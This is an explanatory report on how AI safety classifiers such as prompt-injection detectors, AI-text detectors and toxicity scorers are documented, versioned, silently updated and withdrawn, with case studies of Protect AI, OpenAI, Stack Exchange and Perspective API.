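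A required confirmation is harder to ignore than a warning. Hugging Face's Transformers library already won't run custom code from a model's repository unless the developer agrees, for example by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. A similar setting for deprecated detectors would make developers decide whether to use them. But it could break working products if the hub introduced it without notice, and a filter that suddenly fails to load may leave a site with no filter. The setting therefore suits new installations better than programs already in use.

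These methods are all aimed at developers and don't reach the teacher or moderator who acts on a result. An organization can instead set rules for acting on results. Stack Exchange (2023), which runs a network of question-and-answer sites, told its moderators in May that a detector's result was no longer acceptable evidence for suspending a user. In its tests, detectors had wrongly flagged 32% (±6 points) of posts written before ChatGPT's release.

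Combining detectors didn't help enough. If two detectors each flag 32% of human posts and their errors are independent, 54% of those posts would be flagged by at least one detector and about 10% by both. Stack Exchange reported similar figures, around 50% and 12%. It also found that users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for using ChatGPT as their share of participation would predict, compared with 0.6 times for users in the United States. Stack Exchange blamed detector bias against non-native English speakers. One commenter objected that people in some countries may use ChatGPT more, which the figures can't rule out.

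The rule went much further than a warning and met much more resistance. It also barred moderators from acting on their own judgment of a text's style, which left a user's voluntary admission as almost the only acceptable evidence of AI use. Moderators went on strike, and by June 9 more than 100 of the network's 538 moderators had signed an open letter, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). Stack Exchange said that use of the detectors had coincided with a steep rise in suspensions of new users. A reply on its discussion site, *Dear SE, please stop disparaging the moderators in the press*, rejected the link between the tools and the suspensions. The company had replaced the policy by late July.

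Stack Exchange didn't name the detectors behind the 32% figure in its policy, so the rate can't be attributed to OpenAI's detector. As Stack Exchange's experience shows, an organization with authority over the people making decisions can forbid a use that a model card can only advise against. Bans on bad evidence and bans on judgment are better kept separate, because Stack Exchange's ban on judgment made its ban on bad evidence harder to accept.

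### What warnings are still good for

A warning takes almost no effort to write. The sentence about students is 256 characters long, and a volunteer seems to have written it. If it stopped even one teacher from making a false accusation, it was worth the effort. Warnings also help careful developers, who look for limitations but can't account for those nobody has published.

Warnings also help after something has gone wrong, even if nobody read them at the time. A student accused based on the GPT-2 detector's output could show the school that the tool's own card advises against using it this way. The card's dated history could help establish whether the school or its supplier had a chance to know about the warning.

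The same record shifts some responsibility from the author to the deployer. That is fair when the warning is specific and the deployer could reasonably have found it, but less fair when the author publishes a vague disclaimer, leaves a misleading score at the top of the page and expects others to discover the failures. A deployer who removes a specific warning from a copied model card should bear more of the blame than one who never received it.

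A warning can help the person affected only if they know which model produced the result. Gault's announcement named OpenAI as the source of AI Writing Check's algorithm, so a student could have traced it to the original model card. Someone whose picture is removed from a website usually has no such information.

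## How versions are marked and followed

A warning or a test score describes one version of a tool, and it may no longer be accurate if the author changes the tool. If the author publishes a better tool, people who installed the old one need a way to find out. Hugging Face keeps a detailed record of changes, but developers have to look for it.

### How a hub stores changes

Hugging Face stores each saved version of a repository as a commit with its own identifier, a string of letters and digits. The history of Protect AI's first prompt-injection detector, *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* (2023), lists 17 commits up to April 2024. Some contain copies of the model saved partway through training. Eight are labeled only "Update README.md", so a reader has to open each one to learn whether the author fixed a typo or added a warning.

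A program can request any of these versions. If it doesn't name one, it gets the latest commit on the repository's main branch, according to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*. To pin a program to one version, the developer adds that version's identifier to the loading code as a "revision". Developers who didn't pin a version can still tell which one they have, because the download command normally saves the files in a folder named after the commit.

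A revision can also be a tag, a label such as "v1.0.0" that an author attaches to a commit. But tags don't reliably fix a version. Bandit, a program that checks Python code for security problems, warns about any download that doesn't name an exact commit. As Bandit's *B615* explains, someone could replace a model's files and keep the existing tag. The check is aimed at attackers, but an author who moved a tag to a retrained filter would also change what developers download under that tag. Bandit's examples don't include `pipeline`, the function in Falconsai's sample code, so the check may not cover it.

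Neither Falconsai's sample code nor Protect AI's specifies a revision, so anyone who copies it gets an unpinned filter. It is unclear how many developers add a pin themselves. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists missing pins among nine common faults in software that uses language models. The paper's detection program found at least one of the nine in 73.5% of 692 open-source projects, but the share with missing pins could be much lower.

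### The dilemma for filters

A filter can change without warning if the site using it hasn't pinned a specific version. If its author uploads retrained weights under the same name, the filter may classify the same content differently after a restart, even though nobody has changed the site's code.

Suppose a forum filters 10,000 messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. If an update raises the filter's false-positive rate from 1% to 3%, wrongly blocked messages rise from 99 to 297 a day, and users will soon complain. If an update instead lowers recall from 90% to 70%, missed harmful messages rise from 10 to 30 a day, which the forum's staff could easily overlook.

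Pinning prevents such surprises but preserves the filter's faults, including any the author has since fixed. Attackers can also keep looking for ways around a filter that never changes.

Developers can often run a project's automated tests on a new version of ordinary software and install it if it passes. The equivalent for a filter is a set of correctly labeled messages, which many small sites don't have. A quicker check is to run both versions of the filter on the same recent messages and read only those on which they disagree. If they disagree on 2% of 10,000 messages, someone has to read 200. This shows which version does better on the site's own messages, but it doesn't show what both versions miss.

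A filter can become outdated even if its version is left unpinned. Hugging Face advises authors to give each variant of a model its own repository, and many authors do the same for new releases. A program that loads Protect AI's first detector without a pin will receive any changes to that repository, including unannounced ones, but it will not automatically switch to the main upgrade, the second detector.

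### Unannounced updates to hosted models

Hub users can inspect a model's history, but customers of a hosted service, which runs the model on the provider's own machines, depend on what the provider discloses. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines the public documentation of nine AI companies that sell access to their own models and seven services that host models. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects a system's behavior and is not publicly disclosed. An undisclosed change to a safety classifier counts, even if the main model stays the same.

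All nine companies offered model names with a date or other version marker, and eight published release notes. But only two flagged safety-relevant changes in those notes, and none tied its content policy to a particular model version. A customer therefore can't look up which policy applied to the version that a published safety test covered.

A model can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Services can also filter the same model differently. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, for example, adds content filtering by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have.

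Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure, so their results don't show how often companies make silent updates. One researcher did the scoring, and the other checked the evidence. The study also excludes models that people download and run themselves. Still, developers who download a model without pinning its version face much the same problem, but they can use the hub's history to investigate afterwards.

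Replicate, one of the hosts, shows that better records are practical. It identifies each version of a model by a hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, and keeps old versions available. A deployer who uses Falconsai's classifier there can record the hash during testing and later check that the same version is still running.

### What names and numbers convey

Many software projects use semantic versioning, in which a version has three numbers, as in 2.1.4. A change in the first number means that programs that use the software may stop working. The second number changes for new features and the third for small fixes. Hugging Face has no such rule for models, and authors usually put any version number in the model's name.

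Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues studied 52,227 language models in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024). They read a sample of 384 names by hand and found 148 naming patterns. Only about 5% of the names included a version.

They also looked for changes that authors hadn't announced. They compared the hashes of weight files to find when an author had replaced one. Neither the model's name nor its documentation reflected 40.87% of these replacements. Some of them may not have affected the model's output, because saving the same weights in a different format also changes the hash. But a developer can't tell a harmless conversion from a retrained model if the author doesn't describe the change.

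Where authors did use version numbers, going from v1 to v2 involved about 31 changes on average, compared with 10 for a step such as v1.0 to v1.1. The kinds of changes didn't differ significantly, so the researchers suspect that authors often choose the numbers arbitrarily. Version numbers can also mislead when someone retrains another developer's model. Storey and McCardle's retrained detector has "v1" in its name although they built it on Protect AI's v2, so someone comparing the names could mistake it for the older model.

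Fixes made on another site can also reach a model hub late or not at all. Many authors develop a model on GitHub and publish the finished files on Hugging Face. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared activity on the two sites for 325 families of models. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to appear on Hugging Face, and some never did. For example, the developers of an Indonesian language model updated its GitHub repository repeatedly in July and August 2020 but didn't update its Hugging Face page until September 22, and then copied over only a few of the changes. The average is a rough estimate because the study mostly compared the timing of activity and didn't trace each fix from one site to the other.

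### The link to a newer version

Hugging Face offers authors one standard way to point users to a successor. The author adds a line to the metadata of the old model's card:

`new_version: username/updated-model`

The old page then shows a banner linking to the new model. If that model's card also names a successor, Hugging Face links directly to the latest one, so a visitor to version 1 sees a link to version 3.

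The field is useful, but it shows only that a newer version exists. An author would fill it in the same way whether the new filter runs slightly faster or replaces one with a serious fault. An author who finds a fault but has no replacement has nothing to put in the field. The banner, like other notices on a model's page, also doesn't reach developers who never visit the page.

Hugging Face's guide describes metadata fields for details such as language, license, training data, base model, task and test results, but none for marking a model as deprecated or unreliable. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* lists similar fields in its summary of the full specification. Authors can add a tag such as "deprecated", since the site accepts any tag, but the guide doesn't mention a warning for it. The "not-for-all-audiences" tag already triggers a warning, so a similar one for deprecated models should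 be technically easy to add.

### Protect AI's two detectors

The first of the two detectors on Protect AI's pages dates from November 2023, and its card names another company, Laiyer.ai, as having trained it. Protect AI published the second in April 2024. On April 22, the day it added files for the second detector, Protect AI also edited the first one's card. That edit probably added the line near the top that tells readers a newer version exists and gives its name.

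The rest of the first detector's card still promotes it. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* (2023) reports 99.99% accuracy, and its sample code loads the first detector. That detector's much lower result on unfamiliar prompts appears only on the second detector's card, where Protect AI compares the two.

| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on its own evaluation set | 99.99% | 99.93% |
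| Accuracy on 20,000 prompts from other datasets | 94.8% | 95.25% |
| Attacks missed among those prompts, by calculation | About 40 | About 26 |
| Harmless prompts flagged among them, by calculation | About 1,000 | About 920 |
| Monthly downloads | About 90,000 (April 2026) | About 293,000 (March 2026) |

An accuracy of 99.99% means one error in 10,000 prompts, while 94.8% means about one in 19. Someone who reads only the old card would expect about 500 times fewer errors than Protect AI later found. If they followed the link and compared the headline figures, they might conclude that the older detector was better.

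The old card also gives less information about the detector's limits. It lists English as the detector's language and has a warning that the detector may do badly on styles or topics missing from its training data, but it lacks the warning about false alarms on system prompts that Protect AI put on the newer card. Adding that warning and the 94.8% figure would have taken a few minutes.

The download figures suggest that many programs never switched. About two years after the second detector came out, the first still accounted for nearly a quarter of the pair's combined downloads. Monthly downloads of the second had risen by then from the 151,000 that Hugging Face showed in March 2025. The comparison between the two detectors is rough because their latest figures are a month apart. The figure for the first comes from a listing by Mixpeek, which sells tools for processing media.

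People who build new models seem to have chosen the second detector. HikmaAI started from it, as did Storey and McCardle, and LLM Guard's documentation names it. The old card still advertises the first detector for use in LLM Guard and LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models. As with Meta's old detector, much of the remaining traffic may come from programs that nobody has updated, but the public figures can't confirm this.

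Staying with the old version does little harm in this case. The second detector makes only about 90 fewer errors per 20,000 prompts, so the first could easily do better on another site's messages. Continued use of Meta's first Prompt Guard is more worrying because its replacement caught far more attacks in Meta's own test.

### How often developers switch models

Developers in general seldom replace the models they use. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) followed 323 open-source GitHub projects through 4,988 releases. Starting from each project's first use of a hub model, they compared the models loaded by each release with those loaded by the next, making 2,814 comparisons in all. They also recorded changes to ordinary software libraries across the same pairs of releases.

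| | Hub models | Software libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Release pairs with a change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Share of changes that were additions | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Share that were removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Share that were replacements by another model or library | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Share that were version updates | Not a separate category | 38.9% |
| Changes that developers documented | 37.9% | 66.7% |

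Models tended to accumulate across releases. In release lines where the number of models grew, it typically doubled, and in 41.2% of those lines developers only added models. Developers replaced one model with another in only 25 of the 2,814 release pairs (about 0.9%). Moving from Protect AI's first detector to its second would count as a replacement because the two have different names.

Developers gave a reason for 328 of the 1,426 model changes, most often that they wanted a new feature or needed another model for testing. Only 12 of the 328 involved an outdated model or a feature that the project was dropping. This suggests that notices from model authors rarely prompt a switch, although developers gave no reason for most changes.

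The study covers all kinds of models, few of which are likely to be filters. Its method also can't detect when an author replaces the weights without changing the model's name. But Banyongrakkul and colleagues selected active projects with regular releases and orderly version numbers, and neglected projects probably replace their models even less often.

Publishers and reusers also disagree about what would help. In the 2026 survey by Ajibode and colleagues, publishers most wanted naming rules, enforced version numbers and a diagram of how models derive from one another. Reusers put mandatory model cards first, followed by a duty to disclose which models a new one builds on. Dependence on unmaintained models was among the top three concerns for only 22.0% of publishers and 9.5% of reusers.

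The two groups also gave different answers about where information belongs. For test results, 65.0% of publishers said they use the README file, while reusers' most common answer was the model card, at 37.7%. On Hugging Face these are the same file, so some of the disagreement may be about terminology. The survey recorded what people said they do and want, not which versions they run.

### What a version note should contain

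Developers mainly need version notes for ordinary software to find out whether their programs will still work. A new version of a safety filter can accept the same input and return the same set of labels as the old one, so programs that use it keep running, but block different content. The author could call this a minor update under semantic versioning.

Protect AI's note on its second detector mentions a new training dataset, better accuracy and changes in response to users' feedback. It also gives the first detector's four overall scores for comparison with the second's. The overall scores don't show which kinds of attacks the second detector catches more or less often than the first.

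A score can improve overall while falling in one category. Suppose a test contains 1,000 direct attacks, typed by a user, and 100 indirect ones, hidden in documents.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks caught | 900 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Indirect attacks caught | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Overall recall | 87% | 89% |

The new version has higher overall recall, but anyone using it to protect an AI agent that reads email would be worse off. A version note therefore needs to report recall for each kind of harmful content and the false-positive rate for each kind of harmless content, with both versions tested on the same items.

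The note should also give the number of verdicts that changed in each direction. Protect AI's second detector made about 90 fewer errors than the first. It could have corrected 90 errors and introduced none, or corrected 500 and introduced 410. The second case would be much more disruptive, because the new detector would misjudge hundreds of prompts that the old one handled correctly.

A threshold chosen for one version may not suit the next, because a score of 0.8 may not mean the same in both. Meta compared its Prompt Guard versions fairly, at the same false-positive rate, but did not report the thresholds. Without them, a deployer can collect a few thousand harmless messages, score them with the new version and choose the threshold that flags the same share as the old version did. The deployer would still have to check recall on harmful messages.

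The note also has to describe any change in policy, meaning what the author now counts as harmful. Protect AI describes the second detector's training data as "focusing solely on prompt injections in English" and warns that this version doesn't detect jailbreaks. The first detector's training data included a collection of jailbreak prompts, according to Mixpeek's listing. A developer who relied on the first detector to catch jailbreaks might lose some protection by upgrading. The second still caught most jailbreaks in Fomin's test, so the loss may be small, but Protect AI gives no figure for either version.

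Protect AI had already run both detectors on the same 20,000 prompts, so it could have counted the changed verdicts without more testing. Separate results for each kind of attack would have required someone to sort the prompts by attack type first.

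## How tools are withdrawn and what remains

Authors can point users to a better version of a tool if they have one. If they don't, or if they no longer want to maintain the tool, they have to decide how much of it to leave available. Their options range from adding a sentence on the model card to switching off a server.

### From a notice to a shutdown

| Step | New users | Products already using the tool | Copies elsewhere |
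|---|---|---|---|
| Notice on the page | Can download it, and see the notice if they visit the page | Carry on | Keep working, usually without the notice |
| Link to a successor | Can download it, and see what to use instead if they visit the page | Carry on with the old tool | Keep working, usually without the link |
| Restricted access | Need approval | Carry on from a stored copy, but need approval for a fresh download | Keep working |
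| Removal of the files | Can't get it from that page | Carry on from a stored copy, but can't download a fresh one | Keep working |
| Closure of a hosted service | Can't use it | Get no more results | Don't exist, unless the provider also released the files |

Closing a hosted service ends all use of it at once, because it runs only on the provider's machines, but removing files from a hub stops only new downloads from that page. If Falconsai deleted its image filter, Replicate could keep running its own copy, and so could any company that had saved the files.

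Removal also affects products unevenly. A server that keeps its own copy of the model can carry on, while one that downloads it at every start will fail at the next restart. The outcome depends on the server's setup, not on how much harm the filter's errors do there.

When a filter stops responding, the application around it may block all content or let it all through unchecked. Users will complain within minutes if everything is blocked, but a site that lets everything through may run for weeks before anyone notices the filter is gone. Losing even a poor filter this way can leave a site worse off, because the site then catches no unsafe content at all. Falconsai's filter, for example, caught only about 41% of the unsafe pictures in the test by KidsNanny's makers.

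Deleting a whole repository also deletes its model card. If Protect AI deleted the card for its detector, HikmaAI's compressed copy would keep working, but its users would have nowhere to look up the detector's limits. Deleting only the weights would avoid this.

### OpenAI's text classifier

OpenAI closed a tool that it had described as weak at launch. The tool, a free web app released on January 31, 2023, judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), it caught 26% of the AI-written texts in a "challenge set" of English texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones.

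At those rates, if 10 of 100 essays are machine-written, the classifier flags an average of 2.6 of them and 8.1 of the 90 human-written ones. About three-quarters of the flagged students would be innocent. Most flags would be correct only if more than about 26% of the essays were machine-written. Real essays may be easier to classify than the challenge set, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

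OpenAI was unusually open about the classifier's other faults. It warned that the tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, did much worse in languages other than English, and could give wrong verdicts with extreme confidence on text unlike its training data. It advised against using the classifier as the main basis for a decision. OpenAI said it released the classifier to find out whether imperfect tools like this one are useful.

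OpenAI closed the classifier on July 20, after 170 days. In a notice added to the launch post, it cited the tool's "low rate of accuracy". It didn't publish new test results, so readers can't tell whether the classifier had done worse than the launch figures or OpenAI had decided those figures were too poor.

By giving that reason, OpenAI came close to retracting the tool as well as withdrawing it. But the notice has no advice about verdicts the classifier had already given, so nothing in it prompted a teacher who had accused a student in May to review the case. The notice was also easy to miss. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI’s AI Text Classifier no longer available* reported that the classifier's address showed only a "Page Not Found" message, so people who went back to the tool had to find the old launch post to learn why it was gone.

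Closing the classifier prevented further false accusations based on it, which a warning could not have guaranteed. It also ended outside testing, so a student accused that spring can no longer run other essays through the classifier to show how often it is wrong, and researchers can't check the 9% figure.

OpenAI's older GPT-2 output detector outlasted the company's newer classifier, which OpenAI described at launch as significantly more reliable on text from recent AI systems. OpenAI could shut down the newer classifier in a day because people used it through OpenAI's own website, but the company couldn't recall the older detector's files.

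### Why Perspective API is closing

Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, will close on December 31, 2026. Its toxicity classifier was one of the two examples in the original model card proposal. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the service, explains in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen and that its own mission is changing.

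Jigsaw is withdrawing Perspective for strategic reasons. It hasn't said that the scores are unreliable, so the withdrawal isn't a retraction. A newspaper that relied on Perspective to sort comments in November has no new reason to doubt those results in January, but it will need another tool.

Jigsaw won't help users migrate and doesn't name a successor, though it mentions that Perspective has inspired other tools. It accepted requests for access and higher usage limits until February 2026. It must have announced the closure by then, so existing users had at least ten months to prepare.

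A large body of research also depends on the service, which was free and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 tested Perspective as a baseline for other classifiers. Another 140 used it as a measuring instrument: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 critiqued Perspective itself. The full number is probably higher, since the team could not get the text of 57 papers their search turned up.

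### Scores that changed without notice

Perspective's results had become hard to reproduce long before the closure. Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a version number to record. It announced changes only in an online group, and said it could not announce every update there.

Hartmann and colleagues report that other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, which supplied most of the texts for Harsh and colleagues' ranking of guard models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, which implies a drop from roughly 20,000 to 10,000. Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 language models in the toxicity test of HELM, a well-known set of benchmarks. A language model could therefore look safer than a rival just because someone had tested it later.

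Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, because slurs and coded insults change, but it did damage by not numbering the versions. Until the end of December, researchers can still run old texts through the current model to see whether a result holds. After that, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to check Perspective's labels, including those that Harsh and colleagues used.

To preserve some of this, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective between May and August 2026. They released scores for 5.9 million texts, about 96% of those they tried. Each record has an identifier, six scores and the time of the request, but not the text, which users have to get from the original dataset.

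The maker of a new filter can use this archive to see where the filter's results differ from Perspective's on the same texts. But the archive can't supply a score for a new comment. It also covers only the model as it was in mid-2026, so it won't recover the scores used in older papers. It will become less useful as the original datasets disappear.

Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and labeling guidelines too. Outsiders can measure Perspective's biases, but they cannot explain them without the guidelines and training records. For example, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. The cause could be the choice of training texts, the labelers or their instructions.

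They expect a release to cost Jigsaw very little. That may be optimistic, since Jigsaw would have to check whether it has the right to publish everything. But a handover has worked before. In 2022, Meta transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the nonprofit MLCommons instead of closing it.

### Ten requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues drew up ten requirements for whatever replaces Perspective in research.

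| Requirement | What the successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric behind every result, and give each release a version that others can cite |
| Validity | State what it measures and where that stops applying |
| Contextuality | Take into account who is speaking, who is the target and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Give a score that reflects how far people agree |
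| Multilinguality | Report test results for each language separately |
| Independence | Be open source, belong to no single company and stay separate from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open its weights, training data and labeling rules to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with affected communities, and preserve their disagreements |
| Accountability | Have independent auditors, and publish their findings and the fixes |
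| Sustainability | Draw money from several institutions, so that it survives the loss of any one |

One view is that no available classifier meets the requirements for both reproducibility and validity. Guard models on a hub are at least easier to preserve, because a developer can pin one to an exact commit and keep it after its maker stops maintaining it. But some guards apply a written policy that the user supplies, so two researchers who use the same guard with different policies are measuring different things. Few people record which wording they used.

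Some of the requirements will be hard to combine. A tool that considers who is speaking and who is the target needs personal data about both, often about people who already face abuse. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this conflict with privacy but don't estimate what their proposal would cost. They based the requirements on the failures of one tool, which are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it.

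### How software leaves a retired model

It is too early to know how Perspective's users will cope, but many developers have already had to replace language models that their providers shut down. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes in which developers moved away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82% of these moves came after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%). The median move came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement.

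The raw figure was 72%. Two people checked a sample of 300 changes by hand and found that many weren't real migrations, especially among those made before a shutdown, so Kim adjusted the estimate. The checkers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a live product and 45% as planned changes with no sign of a failure. Most of the rest were cleanup.

Longer notice seems to help. About 89% of the moves away from Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, were late. For OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice, only about 13% were. In Kim's adjusted statistical model, the odds of a late move are proportional to

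(days of notice)<sup>−1.36</sup>,

so doubling the notice cuts the odds by about 61%. The real pattern is less tidy. One OpenAI model had six months' notice, and 97% of the moves away from it were still late. The Assistants API was also unusual because leaving it meant rewriting code, which may have made developers plan ahead. Across 13 retirements, the link between notice and lateness was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

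Having been through a retirement before didn't seem to make developers act earlier. In the 85 projects that faced more than one retirement, 73% of the moves were late both the first time and on later occasions.

The most important finding for filters is that the old model had failed silently in 14 of 180 genuine moves (8%). In these cases, the program caught the error and carried on with an empty or made-up result. One app that identified breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. A content filter with the same fault could label everything "safe".

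Kim's study includes only developers who recorded a move, so it misses products that nobody repaired. It also covers an easier change than the one Perspective's users face. Most developers in the study switched to another model from the same provider, and only 8% changed providers. Perspective's users can't switch to a successor from Jigsaw, so they will have to find a different tool, choose a new threshold and check what it blocks.

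### Datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Files on a hub can survive a withdrawal, much as public datasets do. Two well-documented examples are MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of face photographs, and DukeMTMC, a set of videos recorded on Duke University's campus. Their creators took both down in 2019 after an investigation raised ethical concerns about how the images were collected.

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan sampled about a fifth of the papers that cited these datasets or their derivatives. Among the sampled papers published in 2020, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC. Scaling up gives roughly 270 and 370 uses in the year after the withdrawal.

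After MS-Celeb-1M was removed, copies were still on two public archives, and 20 GitHub repositories offered models trained on it. DukeMTMC was removed more thoroughly, since Peng and colleagues couldn't find the original. But researchers kept using two derived datasets that still contained its images. For a safety tool, the equivalent of these derived datasets would be its compressed and retrained versions.

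The withdrawal of MS-Celeb-1M also took its license offline. The license had banned redistribution and allowed only noncommercial research. Of the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues found with models trained on the data, only three stated the same restriction. People who came across the data later would have had trouble finding the original terms.

Use may decline with time. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues found. The two studies used different search methods, so the drop is weak evidence of a decline.

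Part of the problem was that the creators hadn't clearly asked people to stop. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) compared six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or cut back. Three had vanished from their websites, which gave no explanation. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over." Only the creators of Tiny Images, a collection with offensive labels, asked people to stop using it and to delete their copies.

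Luccioni and colleagues propose that creators publish a deprecation report with six parts:

- the reasons for the decision
- a plan for ending access and dealing with derived versions
- a way to appeal
- a timeline
- rules for access afterwards
- a check by conferences that new papers don't use the data

Luccioni and colleagues also want a permanent identifier for each dataset and a central list of deprecated ones. In their hypothetical example, a lab emails everyone who downloaded a collection of faces, removes it after 30 days and keeps one copy for approved auditors. The author of an ordinary hub model couldn't send those emails, because Hugging Face's download logs are anonymized. Luccioni and colleagues haven't tested whether deprecation reports reduce use, but their plan for derived versions addresses the main weakness that Peng and colleagues found.

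### Yanked packages and retracted papers

Some package managers let authors withdraw a release without deleting it. npm, which serves JavaScript, only warns developers who install a deprecated release, but Cargo, which serves the programming language Rust, lets an author "yank" a release. New projects then get another version that meets their requirements, while existing projects that recorded the exact version can keep using it because the files stay on the server. PyPI, the main source of Python packages, added yanking in 2020, too recently for the main study of yanking to have much data on PyPI's version.

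*An Empirical Study of Yanked Releases in the Rust Package Registry* (Li, Cogo and Bezemer, 2022) covers 48,823 Rust packages. Of these, 9.6% had at least one yanked release, and 46% had directly adopted a release that was yanked, in some cases perhaps before it was yanked. Only 5.3% of packages included an explanation for the yanking. For 4,158 releases, or 1.4% of the total, yanking left Cargo unable to find a version of some component that met the stated requirements.

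Yanking would partly suit safety tools, because it discourages new use without switching off filters already running. But Cargo can usually use another release of the same package, while a program that loads a hub model names a single repository, which may contain no sound version. Automatically switching the program to a different filter would be risky, since the new one could block different content.

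Scientific journals normally leave a retracted paper online and mark it as retracted. Researchers still cite such papers, and Peng and colleagues suggest this is partly because the notice doesn't appear everywhere the paper does. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) followed citations over ten years using a database of 39,449 retracted papers. By its measure, papers that cited retracted work indirectly, through another paper, were harmed more than those that cited it directly, and the harm grew with each further step.

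A likely reason is that people further from the source are less likely to see the notice. The same would apply to a developer who uses a compressed copy of a retrained version of a detector. The comparison has limits, because a scientist may cite a retracted paper to criticize it, whereas a program that loads a bad filter is using it.

### Removing the files or retracting the claims

Deleting files is harder to justify for most safety tools than for face datasets, because a face dataset can violate people's privacy merely by being available. A nudity detector's weights do little harm until someone relies on them, usually because of what a web page claims about the detector.

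Old files also have legitimate uses. Researchers need them to repeat earlier experiments and to check whether a new tool is better on the same data. Someone who suspects that a filter treated their posts unfairly may need that exact version to prove it. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of a large collection of captioned web images, argues against retraction partly for this reason, and prefers a stricter license that would limit use outside research. Such terms are easily lost, as happened with MS-Celeb-1M's license.

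A notice does not help people who never see it. Deleting Meta's outdated first Prompt Guard would stop its millions of monthly downloads, but some programs that still load it would lose their filter without warning. Leaving the files up also lets attackers study a filter that some sites still use, though a determined attacker may already have a copy.

An author can instead keep the files and retract the claims. For a detector, this would mean replacing the headline score with a dated statement of what went wrong and removing the sample code so that people are less likely to install it. The old card would remain in the hub's commit history for anyone who needed to check the original claims. Protect AI could do this with the outdated card for its first detector.

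Retracting the claims about a tool is easy and leaves the evidence intact, but it doesn't change how products already using the tool behave. That is tolerable for a filter that is merely worse than its successor, but much less so for a detector that teachers use to accuse students, because each further use can harm someone. Restricting access is a reasonable compromise in such cases because auditors can still get the files while casual users can't, although existing copies will keep working.

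The provider of a hosted service can also stop answering requests without destroying the model. According to Kim, Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models. A provider that did the same for a classifier could let an independent tester examine disputed verdicts years later. OpenAI didn't say in its closure notice whether it had kept its text classifier.

A tool's page can stay up even if its author deletes the files. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends that sites hosting test datasets keep a permanent page for each deprecated dataset, with its original description and a report on why it was deprecated. If model hubs did the same, a developer who followed an old link to a detector would find an explanation instead of an error message.

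Some tools no longer have an author to write that explanation. For abandoned AI tests, *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes letting government agencies, industry bodies or public-interest groups deprecate them, provided these groups are especially open about their motives. That condition would matter for safety tools because competitors ran some of the most damaging tests of free filters, including Fomin's and the one by KidsNanny's makers.

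## Rules that authors, hubs and deployers could adopt

Any rule about reporting failures has to specify who does the work. A filter's author may have stopped answering messages, a rival may have run the only outside test, and most developers who use the filter may never have opened its page. Some people want authors to disclose what they know and let users judge. Others want hubs to enforce minimum standards, or deployers to do their own testing.

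### Who should be responsible

One argument for disclosure is that authors know the most about their tools, because they chose the training data, decided what counted as harmful and saw which tests went badly. Sharing what they know takes little extra work and lets deployers choose a filter that fits their policy. Authors who earn nothing from a tool might also stop publishing if they had heavier duties than disclosure.

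Hugging Face takes roughly this position. It advises authors to document limitations "so users can make informed choices" but doesn't require them to. EU lawmakers took a similar view in the preamble to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to the European Commission's *Recital 89*, developers of free and open-source AI components "should be encouraged" to use model cards. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, welcomes the Act's exemptions for such developers but cautions that they are "not blank cheques". Encouragement alone has not worked well. In October 2022, only about one in twenty model cards on Hugging Face discussed the model's limitations.

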